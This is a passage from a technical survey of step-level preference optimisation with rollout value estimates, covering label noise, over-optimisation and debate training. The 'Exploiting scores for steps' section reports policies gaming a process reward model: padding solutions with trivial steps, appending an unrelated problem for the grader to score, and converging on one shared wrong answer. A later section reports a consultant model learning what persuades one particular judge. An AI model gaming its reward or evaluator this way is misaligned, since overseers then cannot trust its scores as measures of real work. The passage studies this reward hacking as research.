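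The main experiments in these studies used models with 7 billion parameters. Newer models score far higher, but the comparisons within each study are still informative.

| Study | Model and tasks | Estimate of a step's value | Preferred and rejected output | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Mistral-7B; mathematics, science and everyday knowledge | Five search passes by the current policy, plus its own rating of the partial answer | Steps with the highest and lowest value after the same prefix | DPO on whole solutions, with similar compute | 32.2 against 32.9 on MATH |
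| Setlur and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama-2-7B; mathematics | Whether any of five continuations by the fine-tuned model succeeds | A correct solution, and an incorrect one cut off at the step that ruins it | Imitation of solutions by stronger models | Same accuracy with about an eighth of the problems |
| Xiong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B; shopping, databases and household tasks | Average of five rollouts by an agent trained to imitate the expert | The expert's remaining actions, and the agent's | DPO on whole trajectories | Average reward of 69.4 against 66.4 |
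| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeekMath-7B; mathematics with a Python interpreter | Average over a tree search that looks one step ahead | Steps with a higher and a lower value after the same prefix | DPO on whole solutions | 59.5 against 57.1 on MATH |

### Steps against whole solutions

The comparison by Xie and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of finer labels. Their baseline runs DPO on complete solutions, with the same scoring and a similar compute budget. Both methods draw new samples from the policy as it trains. Another variant compares steps but takes all its samples from the initial policy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

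| Test | Before DPO | Whole solutions, fresh samples | Steps, initial policy's samples | Steps, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| MATH | 28.9 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 60.6 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| SciQ (science, not used in training) | 80.8 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 54.1 | 63.1 | 68.5 | 74.8 |

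Comparing steps instead of whole solutions made little difference in mathematics. The gain on GSM8K was about the size of the standard error, which is 1.1 points for a score near 80% on about 1,300 test problems. On MATH, comparing whole solutions did slightly better. Comparing steps had a large advantage only on CommonsenseQA, where it led by 11.7 points, but fine-tuning the model to answer without writing out its reasoning gave a higher score there, 79.3.

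Noisy estimates may be one reason for the small gains. The search makes five passes per step. At the first step of a mathematics solution, it divides them among five candidates, so each gets about one on average. With a single rollout per step, the labels for steps A and B from the running example would favour A in only 60% of the cases without a tie.

The policy's rating of its own work is informative mainly when the prompt includes the reference answer, so it works largely as another check against that answer. The rating is the policy's confidence that a partial solution is heading in the right direction, and the search adds it to a score of 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one. On MATH, the rating ranked a good solution above a bad one 77% of the time with the answer in the prompt and 48% without it, which is no better than chance. On GSM8K, the figures were 75% with the answer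 and 62% without it.

Chen and colleagues found a more consistent advantage from comparing steps. Their method, SVPO, adds a value model to the policy as a single layer that predicts the search's values. A term in the loss pulls DPO's scaled contrast towards the difference between the predicted values of the two steps.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
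| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9 | 57.1 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| SVPO without the added term | 80.2 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| SVPO | 81.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 34.2 |

The added term limits the damage from a wrong label. With a hard label alone, the contrast for a stored pair has no finite optimum. If the value model's estimates for the two steps differ by 0.2, the two terms balance at a scaled contrast of about 0.4. The value model learns from every step in the trees, so its prediction can also differ from an individual label. Adding the term raised all four scores by 0.9 to 2.1 points.

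SVPO's search values are biased towards steps that lead to a quick finish. A search pass scores 1 if it reaches a right solution within one more step, −1 if it reaches a wrong one, and 0 if the solution is still unfinished. Suppose half the passes through one step finish, and 70% of those are right. The step's average is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2. If only a tenth of the passes through another step finish, but all of them are right, its average is 0.1. The first step would then score higher, although the second leads to more reliable solutions. This bias should weaken as the search tree grows.

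### Finding the step that ruins a solution

For each problem, Setlur and colleagues sample eight incorrect solutions from a model trained to imitate correct ones. They score every step by sampling continuations from it, then cut the solution off after the first step with the lowest score. The shortened solution becomes the rejected output, and a complete correct solution becomes the preferred one.

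Their completer is a best-of-5 policy: it writes five continuations and keeps a correct one if there is any. They use a single draw from this policy per step, so a step scores 1 if any of the five continuations succeeds and 0 if all fail. If one continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the value under this completer is

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

They made this choice because a higher success rate means less variance once the rate is close to 1, and because measuring steps against a stronger policy leaves more room for improvement.

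When both steps are promising, the best-of-5 rule reduces the variance but shrinks the gap between their values proportionally more. A and B have values of 0.99 and 0.97 under the best-of-5 policy, so the gap is 0.02, and the standard error of the difference is 0.20. With a plain average of the same five continuations, the gap is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.31. The rule works better for separating a viable step from one that almost always leads to failure. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.02, the gap is 2.6 standard errors under the best-of-5 rule and 2.1 with plain averages.

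On hard problems, the rule can identify the wrong step as the mistake. If a single continuation succeeds 30% of the time from a sound step, all five fail 17% of the time. A solution with six such steps before its real mistake has a 67% chance of being cut off too early. The rejected output then contains only sound steps.

Imitating the model's own correct solutions gave the same accuracy as doubling the number of synthetic problems, and per-step DPO gave the same accuracy as using eight times as many. Ordinary DPO, which paired correct solutions with complete incorrect ones, did no better than the starting model, even after the researchers tuned beta. Finding the mistake therefore seems to matter, but cutting a solution at its mistake also shortens the rejected output. A control that cut incorrect solutions at a random step would help separate the two effects.

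The eightfold figure refers to the number of problems generated by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and excludes the computation needed for sampling. Sampling five continuations per step for eight incorrect solutions of six steps each takes 240 continuations per problem.

### The link to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. This older method imitates the reference model's steps, but gives more weight to steps with a high advantage:

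$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\sum_i \exp\!\big(\mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}(s_i,a_i)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi(a_i|s_i)\Big]$$

At each prefix, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each step by $\exp(\mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With a beta of 0.1, step A's weight is 2.7 times step B's, the same ratio that the formula for DPO's optimum gave for the true values.

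The proof assumes pairs that share a prefix and labels that in effect follow the Bradley-Terry model, with advantages as the rewards. The practical method uses hard labels, and its pairs share only the problem, so training also lowers the probability of correct opening steps in a rejected solution. The theorem describes the optimum that the method approximates, but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy reaches it.

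A small experiment shows what can go wrong with the estimates. The researchers trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to find paths in star-shaped graphs. The model sees a list of connections and must write the path from the centre to a given end point. Only the first node after the centre requires planning, since the model can copy the rest. Trained by imitation, the model memorised that node for the training graphs, which doesn't help with new ones.

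Per-step DPO, with five rollouts per step and new estimates at every update, sharply reduced the test error when it started from an early stage of imitation training. It brought no improvement when it started from an over-trained model, which had memorised the training graphs. The model's rollouts succeeded on those graphs, so the estimates didn't reveal its weakness, and more rollouts on the same graphs would not have revealed it either.

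The same problem could affect larger experiments. Xie and colleagues run their search on mathematics problems already used in their model's imitation training, and Xiong and colleagues use a completer trained on the same expert trajectories that it later scores. Such a completer may succeed more often from an expert's step because it has memorised how the expert continued. Estimating values on problems left out of training would avoid this.

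### Agents and conversations

Xiong and colleagues developed the method of overlapping pairs described earlier, in which an agent tries its own next action at each point along an expert trajectory generated by GPT-4. A completer then generates five rollouts after the agent's action and five after the expert's. The pair is added to the training data if the expert's average reward exceeds the agent's by a set threshold and the agent's attempt ends with a lower reward than the expert's. The expert's side is always preferred, so the rollouts only determine which pairs to keep.

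The loss combines DPO on these pairs, DPO on whole trajectories and imitation of the expert. After each round, the updated agent generates new attempts for the next round. The baseline, ETO, also trains on the agent's failures but compares only whole trajectories. The table gives average rewards as percentages. The household tasks were in settings new to the agent.

| Training | Shopping | Databases | Household tasks |
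|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ETO, best round | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| Step-level method, round 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Step-level method, round 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| Step-level method, round 4 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Step-level method, round 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 |

After one round, the step-level method was behind ETO's best round on all three benchmarks. The headline results use each method's best round on each benchmark, which favours lucky rounds for both. The tests are also small. The household benchmark has 134 tasks, so a lead of 2.3 points is about three tasks. However, the step-level method also beat ETO with three other base models on shopping and databases, by 2.3 to 5.8 points.

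In the later tests of hierarchical preference learning, ETO and the step-level method performed almost the same in the same three environments. Using groups of several actions worked better, so the useful unit for agents may be longer than a single action.

In the original study, the imitation term contributed more than either DPO term. Removing it lowered the database score from 61.3 to 31.7, compared with 58.0 without the step-level term and 59.3 without the whole-trajectory term. Xiong and colleagues point out that DPO controls only the relative probability of two outputs, while an agent usually has far more wrong actions than right ones. Probability that leaves both outputs is therefore likely to go to a wrong action, which is an instance of the displacement problem.

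In conversations, the user's replies also vary between rollouts. *CollabLLM* uses a simulated user to write them, so its estimates average over the user's later turns as well as the model's. Suppose a single rollout's score has a variance of 0.25, half of which comes from differences between simulated users. If both candidate responses are tried on the same eight users, and each user affects both scores equally, that half cancels when the scores are subtracted. The standard error of the difference then falls from 0.25 to 0.18, as it would with twice as many rollouts. In debate, which also has several turns, soft targets beat ordinary DPO in the earlier result, which suggests that the size of the estimated gap is worth keeping.

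### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues also gave the same kind of step-level rewards to PPO, which learns online from the agent's own actions. Averaged over the shopping, database and two household tests, PPO scored 64.8, against 69.4 for their DPO method. The two were close on databases, at 60.2 and 61.3. PPO with only a final reward averaged 42.0, below the 60.6 of the imitation-trained agent it started from. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. Such a large drop probably means that PPO was badly tuned for these tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about online reinforcement learning in general.

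In mathematics, by contrast, the reported gains were larger with PPO than with DPO. Math-Shepherd trained a process reward model on rollouts and then used it in PPO. Starting from a version of Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy by 6.4 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on MATH. Xie and colleagues used DPO and gained 4.8 and 3.3 points, but they started from a version of Mistral-7B trained on different data. Their method has the practical advantage of needing no separate reward model.

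Kazemnejad and colleagues later developed a version of PPO that works well even with few rollouts per estimate, which weakens the case for avoiding online training. DPO can still reuse a stored set of pairs, which helps when each rollout is slow.

### What the ablations show about noise

Few experiments vary the estimates and measure both the quality of the labels and the performance of the trained model.

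| What changed | Study | Label quality measured | Trained model measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rollouts | Xiong and colleagues | Yes | No | Five were about as good as more |
| Number of rollouts | *Structured Multi-Level Modeling* | Yes | Yes | Eight were about as good as more |
| Completer | Xiong and colleagues | Yes | No | The most accurate labels came from Llama-2-13B, the best shopping agent |
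| Learned reward model in place of rollouts | Xiong and colleagues | No | Yes | Scores fell by 1.4 to 2.4 points |
| Reference solutions added to the search | Xie and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Labels and trained model both improved |
| Four candidates at first and then two, instead of three throughout | Xie and colleagues | No | Yes | Average over seven tests rose from 83.3 to 83.9 |
| Pairs from correct solutions added | Setlur and colleagues | No | Yes | Lower error on MATH at every dataset size |

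The two studies that vary the number of rollouts suggest that five to eight are enough in practice. Steps A and B need 197 each by the earlier calculation because the gap between them is small. Fewer can be enough on average across a dataset if close pairs are rare or a filter removes them, since most of the remaining pairs are clear. If the trained model performs about the same with more rollouts, that result is also hard to interpret unless the researchers adjust beta for each number of rollouts, because more rollouts also strengthen the learned preferences.

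Xiong and colleagues checked their labels for the shopping task against a rule that scores each web page by how well it matches the customer's request. The labels agreed with the rule up to 82% of the time. This check included only pairs whose averages differed by more than 0.35, but in training on shopping data the threshold was only 0.01, so the training pairs were probably labelled less accurately than the checked ones. If two actions have equal values and their averages rarely tie, the expert's average will exceed the agent's by more than 0.01 almost half the time. The method also requires the agent's attempt to end worse than the expert's, which removes some of these pairs.

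For household tasks, where a rollout either succeeds or fails, the threshold was 0.5, so the expert's action needed at least three more successes in five rollouts than the agent's. If both actions have a true success rate of 50%, the expert's passes this test only about 5% of the time. The ablation study covers the parts of the loss and the number of rounds but not the threshold, so it doesn't show whether a strict threshold benefits the trained agent.

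The experiments by Xie and colleagues with reference solutions show the clearest link between cleaner labels and better models. Adding these solutions to the search raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%. MATH accuracy rose from 32.2% to 34.7%, and GSM8K accuracy from 80.7% to 81.8%. If cleaner labels caused the whole improvement, removing most of the label errors added one to three percentage points. But the reference solutions also put correct steps into the training data that the policy might never have written, so the effect of the labels alone could be smaller.

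Some evidence also suggests that policies memorise noisy labels. DPO's log-ratios define an implicit reward, which ranks two steps by how much the policy has raised the probability of each. Chen and colleagues compared this ranking with search-based labels on the training problems and on 200 new problems from each of GSM8K and MATH. The implicit reward agreed well with the labels on the training problems but poorly with those on the new problems, where SVPO's separate value model did better.

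Search errors in the new labels can't explain the drop. Even a perfect ranking would disagree with some of those labels, but it would also disagree with some of the training labels, which came from the same kind of search. A policy that fits the training labels much better than comparable new ones has probably learned some of the errors in the training labels, as the analysis of stored hard labels predicts for a large network.

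### Fresh samples and extra compute

Comparing Xie and colleagues' method with a variant that uses no fresh samples shows how much of the gain depends on them. Fresh samples added less than a point in mathematics, but 5.6 points on ARC-Challenge and 6.3 on CommonsenseQA, so they helped most where the initial model was weak. However, on these two tests and the other question sets, the version with fresh samples also trained for longer, using 47.8% of the training data compared with 19.2% for the version without them.

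Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to use fresh samples. If the policy favours a bad answer that the original model almost never wrote, pairs from the original model will probably never include that answer, so training can't correct it. Fresh samples will include the answer, and it will lose a comparison. They prove that with $n$ bad answers and one best answer, the policy writes only the best one after about $n$ rounds.

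The proof assumes that the best answer wins every comparison and that each round drives the loss to zero. A rejected answer then has a probability of zero and never appears again. If the labels are noisy and the loss still reaches zero, a single flipped label that rejects the best answer would remove it permanently. Real training stops well before zero loss, so a wrongly rejected answer can still reappear. The researchers note that incomplete training also has a drawback, because an answer rejected in one round can return and win against a worse answer in the next.

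The effect of compute is harder to separate from those of the other causes. The step-level agent method took three times as long to train as ETO. Xie and colleagues needed about 30 days of A100 time for one pass through the mathematics problems, although they usually stopped after 30% of the data. They matched compute between their step-level and whole-solution versions, a good reason to trust that comparison more than the others.

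Using compute to answer questions instead of to train the model sometimes worked better. On MATH, sampling many solutions from the model before DPO and taking the most common answer gave more than 35% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for a single answer from the trained policy. On SciQ, the same approach levelled off at about 84%, below the trained policy's 88.6%. SVPO's estimated values helped more in choosing between steps during a test-time search than in training the policy. Training raised MATH accuracy by 2.6 points over imitation, and search guided by the value model added another 7.7.

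## Over-optimisation of estimated values

Most of these experiments report one score per trained model, or at best one per round, so they don't show whether the model was better earlier in training. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the estimated reward while true quality stalls or falls, so detecting it requires measuring both repeatedly during training.

### True quality against distance from the reference model

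The usual plot has true quality on the vertical axis and the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model on the horizontal axis, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). This scale allows comparisons between different losses, learning rates and values of beta. It also covers best-of-n sampling, which writes $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. The standard formula for its divergence is

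$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

In an invented example of the typical pattern, candidate steps have true values with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A checker measures these values exactly, except for one candidate in 1,000, which is a trick with a true value of 0 and a measured value of 1.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | Average measured value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
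| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 4.3 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

Up to about n = 50, selection mostly picks better honest steps. Beyond that, the growing chance of picking the trick outweighs further improvement. At n = 1,000 the true value is lower than with no selection, although the measured value rises throughout. More rollouts would not help, because the example has no sampling noise.

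Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves for reward models in 2023. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled pairs of answers. Smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and the researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy while the gold model measured true quality. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the fitted curve for the gold score as

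$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The gain disappears at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, which might make it immune to over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of beta for each loss. As their measure of true quality, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

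With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference for a given beta and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to this, and IPO kept all the models closer to the reference than the other losses did. The formula for reward models fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall, but not that particular formula.

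Under a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of the data and then deteriorated. At that point training had used each pair at most once, so the decline can't have come from memorising labels over repeated passes.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the loss leaving the policy free to put probability on outputs outside the preference pairs. If two labels for the same pair contradict each other, a policy that puts all its probability on an unseen third answer minimises the DPO loss just as well as one that splits it equally between the two answers in the pair. Rollout labels often conflict in this way when the two answers have similar values. Even without contradictory labels, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data in a small artificial task with a single preference pair.

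A developer could easily miss the decline, because neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size. A length penalty changed the curve but didn't remove the hump. The win rate also rose and then fell as the likelihood of the preferred summaries decreased, which agrees with the earlier evidence that some decline in likelihood is harmless.

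The preferences came from people, so these curves don't measure the effect of rollout noise, but the earlier calculations indicate how quickly rollout labels increase the KL divergence from the reference policy. At a beta of 0.1, the true values of A and B give odds of 73 to 27, which is 0.11 nats from an even split. Fresh hard labels at K = 8 give odds of 2,800 to 1, or 0.69 nats. Divergences add up over the steps of a solution, so ten such choices come to 1.1 nats with the true values and 6.9 with the hard labels. These totals are equivalent to best-of-n sampling from 7 solutions and about 2,700 solutions, respectively.

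### How much optimisation a dataset can support

The most useful distance also depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model published in September 2026. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. Someone compares $M$ pairs of responses, and a policy then uses the results to choose a relevant response while staying within a KL divergence of $D$ from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain is at most

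$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $D$ comes from a general inequality for normal rewards, which says that the gain is at most $D/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. The other part depends on how many responses the dataset contains. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. On average, the policy can do no better than the best of those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

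More data therefore raises the limit very slowly. If $pM$ is 1,000, the limit set by the data is $3.9\sigma$, and ten times as many comparisons raise it to $4.5\sigma$. The useful KL distance grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, from 7.6 to 9.9 nats in this example.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a version for noisy labels. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and their errors are independent, the same upper limit holds, and a suitable policy still achieves the limit's order of growth, up to a constant factor that depends on the amount of noise. The proof compares every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and ranks each response by its share of wins. Each response takes part in many comparisons, so errors in individual labels average out. Labels from separate rollouts also have independent errors, but they don't generally follow the Bradley-Terry model. Labels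 from one search tree share errors, and the theorem doesn't cover a completer's systematic mistakes.

The theory predicts that true quality levels off as the KL budget grows, rather than rising and then falling. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, so the policy's average true reward equals its average proxy reward, and a larger KL budget can never lower true quality. True quality falls only if the proxy differs from this expectation, as a trained reward model or a DPO policy usually does.

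To test the dependence on $M$, the researchers treated the output of a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the highest true reward each proxy could achieve with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The gain from more data clearly diminishes, but for the smallest proxy the predicted formula fits barely better than $\log M$. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured the predicted formula.

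The noisy version changed 33.6% of the labels, close to the flip rate for A and B at K = 8. The researchers drew these labels once and kept them, and each proxy trained on them for a single pass. The growth with $M$ followed nearly the same form. In all the experiments, the researchers selected or reweighted outputs that a fixed model had already generated and did not train a policy, so the results can't show whether DPO, which may move probability to outputs nobody sampled, is subject to the same limit.

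### Fresh noise, reused labels and repeated bias

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update a reward model during training to keep it accurate as the policy changes. Rollouts scored against a reliable answer key don't need this. The completer continues from whatever the policy now writes, so the estimate is as unbiased for unusual steps as for common ones. Whether over-optimisation follows depends on how the errors recur. The estimate for a step in round $t$ is

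$$\hat{Q}_t=Q+b+\varepsilon_t$$

where $Q$ is the value the developer wants, $b$ is a bias that stays the same in every round, and $\varepsilon_t$ is sampling noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/K$. The average over $T$ rounds of new rollouts has a variance of $\sigma^2/(KT)$. If the developer samples once and reuses the result, the variance stays at $\sigma^2/K$ however long training lasts. Neither procedure affects $b$.

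With fresh noise and no bias, continued training should help or do nothing. A single untied label for A and B at K = 8 is wrong 31% of the time, but the majority of nine labels is wrong 11% of the time and the majority of 25 about 2%. Selecting the best of several candidates by noisy estimates doesn't cause a decline either. In the earlier shrinkage example, the winner's estimated value rises about four times as fast as its true value as $n$ grows, but both rise. The curve should therefore level off, with a higher plateau for larger K.

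Averaging cancels noise in the estimated values only if the policy keeps generating both steps. Hard labels with a small beta can make a wrongly rejected step too rare to be sampled again, so an error caused by noise in one round of estimates persists.

When labels are reused, true quality should rise and then fall over training. Flipped labels largely cancel out early on, but in later passes the policy can memorise them, as SVPO's results suggest. Its agreement with the stored labels then keeps rising while true quality falls. A larger K leaves fewer flipped labels to memorise and should make the peak in quality higher and later.

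Experiments with groups of reward models show that errors in a shared dataset can persist. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five copies of a 44-million-parameter reward model for five epochs on the same pairs, with 25% of the labels flipped. The copies differed only in the scoring layer's random starting weights and the order of the data. The study then used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and measured true quality with a larger reward model.

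Averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, though not when they were clean. Each copy's error has a part that all copies share and a part of its own, so the variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{shared})+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{own})}{5}$$

Flipped labels add to the error that all five copies share, because every copy trains on them. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for the spread between them, prevented over-optimisation in the same test. These rules can't detect an error that all five copies make equally. They probably worked because the scores differed most on the unusual answers that best-of-n sampling was most likely to pick because their scores were too high.

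With PPO, the two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which greatly reduced its performance. New rollouts for the same pairs would address the problem more directly because they would replace the flipped labels.

A repeated bias is the most dangerous, because more rollouts make its errors more consistent. In the earlier example, the lenient checker makes B's value appear to be 0.65 when it is really 0.5, but measures A's value correctly as 0.6. The table gives the share of labels that favour B, with ties broken at random.

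| Rollouts per step | Accurate checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% | 58% |
| 64 | 13% | 72% |
| 512 | 0.1% | 95% |

With the lenient checker, noise protects the policy because it keeps the labels close to random. True quality should rise while real differences between steps dominate, then fall once the policy has found steps that score well mainly because of the bias, as with the trick in the best-of-n example. A larger K won't prevent this and could bring it on sooner. A second checker with different weaknesses could prevent it, since the two are less likely to make the same error. A larger beta could also prevent it by stopping the policy before it reaches those steps.

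### Exploiting scores for steps

Online reinforcement learning gives clear examples of repeated bias. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter process reward model and used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter model for solving mathematics problems. The reward model judged each step and then the whole solution.

One version of the reward combined the final verdict $y$, which is 1 or 0, with the share of steps judged correct:

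$$0.6\,y+0.4\,\frac{k}{n}$$

The reward increases with $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of the solution's $n$ steps that pass. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If two of four steps are wrong, $k/n$ is 0.5, but adding six trivial correct steps raises $k/n$ to 0.8 and increases the reward by 0.12. In one example, a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. The reward rose steadily, but this version had the lowest test accuracy of the four the researchers compared.

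Another version divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. Without a penalty to prevent it, the policy merged its whole solution into a single step, which received the full reward. With no limits on the format, the policy appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward model scored that problem instead. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps for the two reward models that scored individual steps, and accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

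In a further test, Rahman and colleagues rewarded agreement with the most common answer among 16 solutions. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but performance collapsed after 150 training steps. The policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and pooling 16 samples could not protect against an error they all shared.

This evidence applies only indirectly to DPO. These policies trained online, so a trick that earned a high reward could spread once the policy produced it. DPO on a fixed dataset can directly reinforce only what the pairs contain, although repeated rounds with new samples bring it closer to online training. The rewards also came from a model that scored each step, not from rollouts. Splitting a calculation into smaller steps doesn't make the final answer more likely to match the answer key, so rollout values don't directly reward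 it.

Estimated values could favour a step with almost no content. Such a step leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it should score above any step that lowers the chance and below any that makes real progress. However, estimates from few rollouts are noisy and will often fail to separate it from steps that make progress.

### Training debaters on a judge's confidence

In their debate study, Arnesen and colleagues trained models with a form of DPO on values estimated from very few rollouts, and tracked the training objective and a separate measure of quality. Two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge sees only the passages of the story that the debaters quote. Each debater gives two speeches, writing each one without seeing the other's speech from the same turn. The judge then states how confident it is in each answer.

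The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on 851 debates and 760 one-sided presentations with human verdicts. Before this training, it gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone persuader 72% of the time, whichever side was right. The debaters were Llama-3-8B models first trained to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4.

To create preference pairs, one debater writes two versions of its opening speech against the same opposing speech. In each of the two resulting branches, the same debater writes two versions of its second speech, again against a single opposing speech. This produces four complete debates, which contain one pair of opening speeches and two pairs of second speeches. An opening speech receives the judge's average confidence over the two debates that contain it, and a second speech receives the confidence from its only debate, so K is 2 for opening speeches and 1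 for second speeches.

Only the verdict follows a second speech, so there is no later text to sample. Both versions also face the same opposing speech, so part of its influence cancels in the comparison. The score may still depend on that particular opposing speech, but two thirds of the pairs avoid most of the noise that affects reasoning steps with a single rollout. Scores for opening speeches are noisier because they also depend on which second speeches follow.

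For the soft-target loss described earlier, Arnesen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 7 for debate and $\beta$ to 0.5, and added a small term that rewards imitation of the better speech. Without that term, a confidence gap of 0.1 would require a log-ratio contrast of 1.4, or a fourfold change in relative odds. Each of two rounds added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. In the second round, they started again from the initial debater and trained it on all the pairs.

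They also tried applying $\gamma$ to the logarithm of the confidence or to its log-odds. These choices emphasise different pairs, as the target probabilities below show. The values of $\gamma$ in the last two columns are only illustrative.

| Confidence in each speech | Plain confidence, γ = 7 | Logarithm, γ = 3 | Log-odds, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
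| 0.99 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

For the comparison, the researchers chose each $\gamma$ so that preferred speeches received the same total weight across the dataset. Standard DPO corresponds to an infinite $\gamma$. After one round, the log-odds and logarithm versions both beat standard DPO by the margin given earlier, but lost to plain confidence, with win rates of 42% and 41%. These results favour soft targets, but they measure how well models trained with each loss persuade the judge they were trained against, not how often that judge reaches the correct answer.

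Judge accuracy is the better measure of quality here, because training never rewards it. The fully trained debater won 67% of debates against an average checkpoint, up from 31% for the initial model. On 433 questions where each model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained model than with the initial one. Training on the judge's expected confidence therefore improved both the objective and true quality over this range.

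The same method brought no such gain for a consultant, a single persuader that argues for a right or wrong answer without an opponent. Training raised the share of cases in which the judge believed the consultant from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate. Averaged over training, the judge's accuracy was 77% with debate and 68% with a consultant. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge saw two consultants side by side, arguing for opposite answers, so seeing both cases accounts for much of debate's advantage. Single-turn debates, in which neither side can reply to the other, worked as well as two-turn debates.

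The models also learned different things. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as the initial one. The consultant quoted less, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues then measured win rates with an untrained GPT-4o as judge. These correlated with the original judge's win rates at 0.98 across debaters but only 0.51 across consultants. The consultant had apparently learned what persuades one particular judge. Sampling more continuations per speech would have measured that judge's repeated bias more precisely without removing it.

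A simple model explains why an opponent matters. Suppose a speaker's persuasiveness has a part $t$, from evidence that helps only the correct side, and a part $u$, from tricks that work equally well for either. Between two copies of a debater the tricks cancel, so accuracy depends on $t$. With a consultant and normally distributed noise of variance 1, the judge is right with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(t+u)+\Phi(t-u)\big]$$

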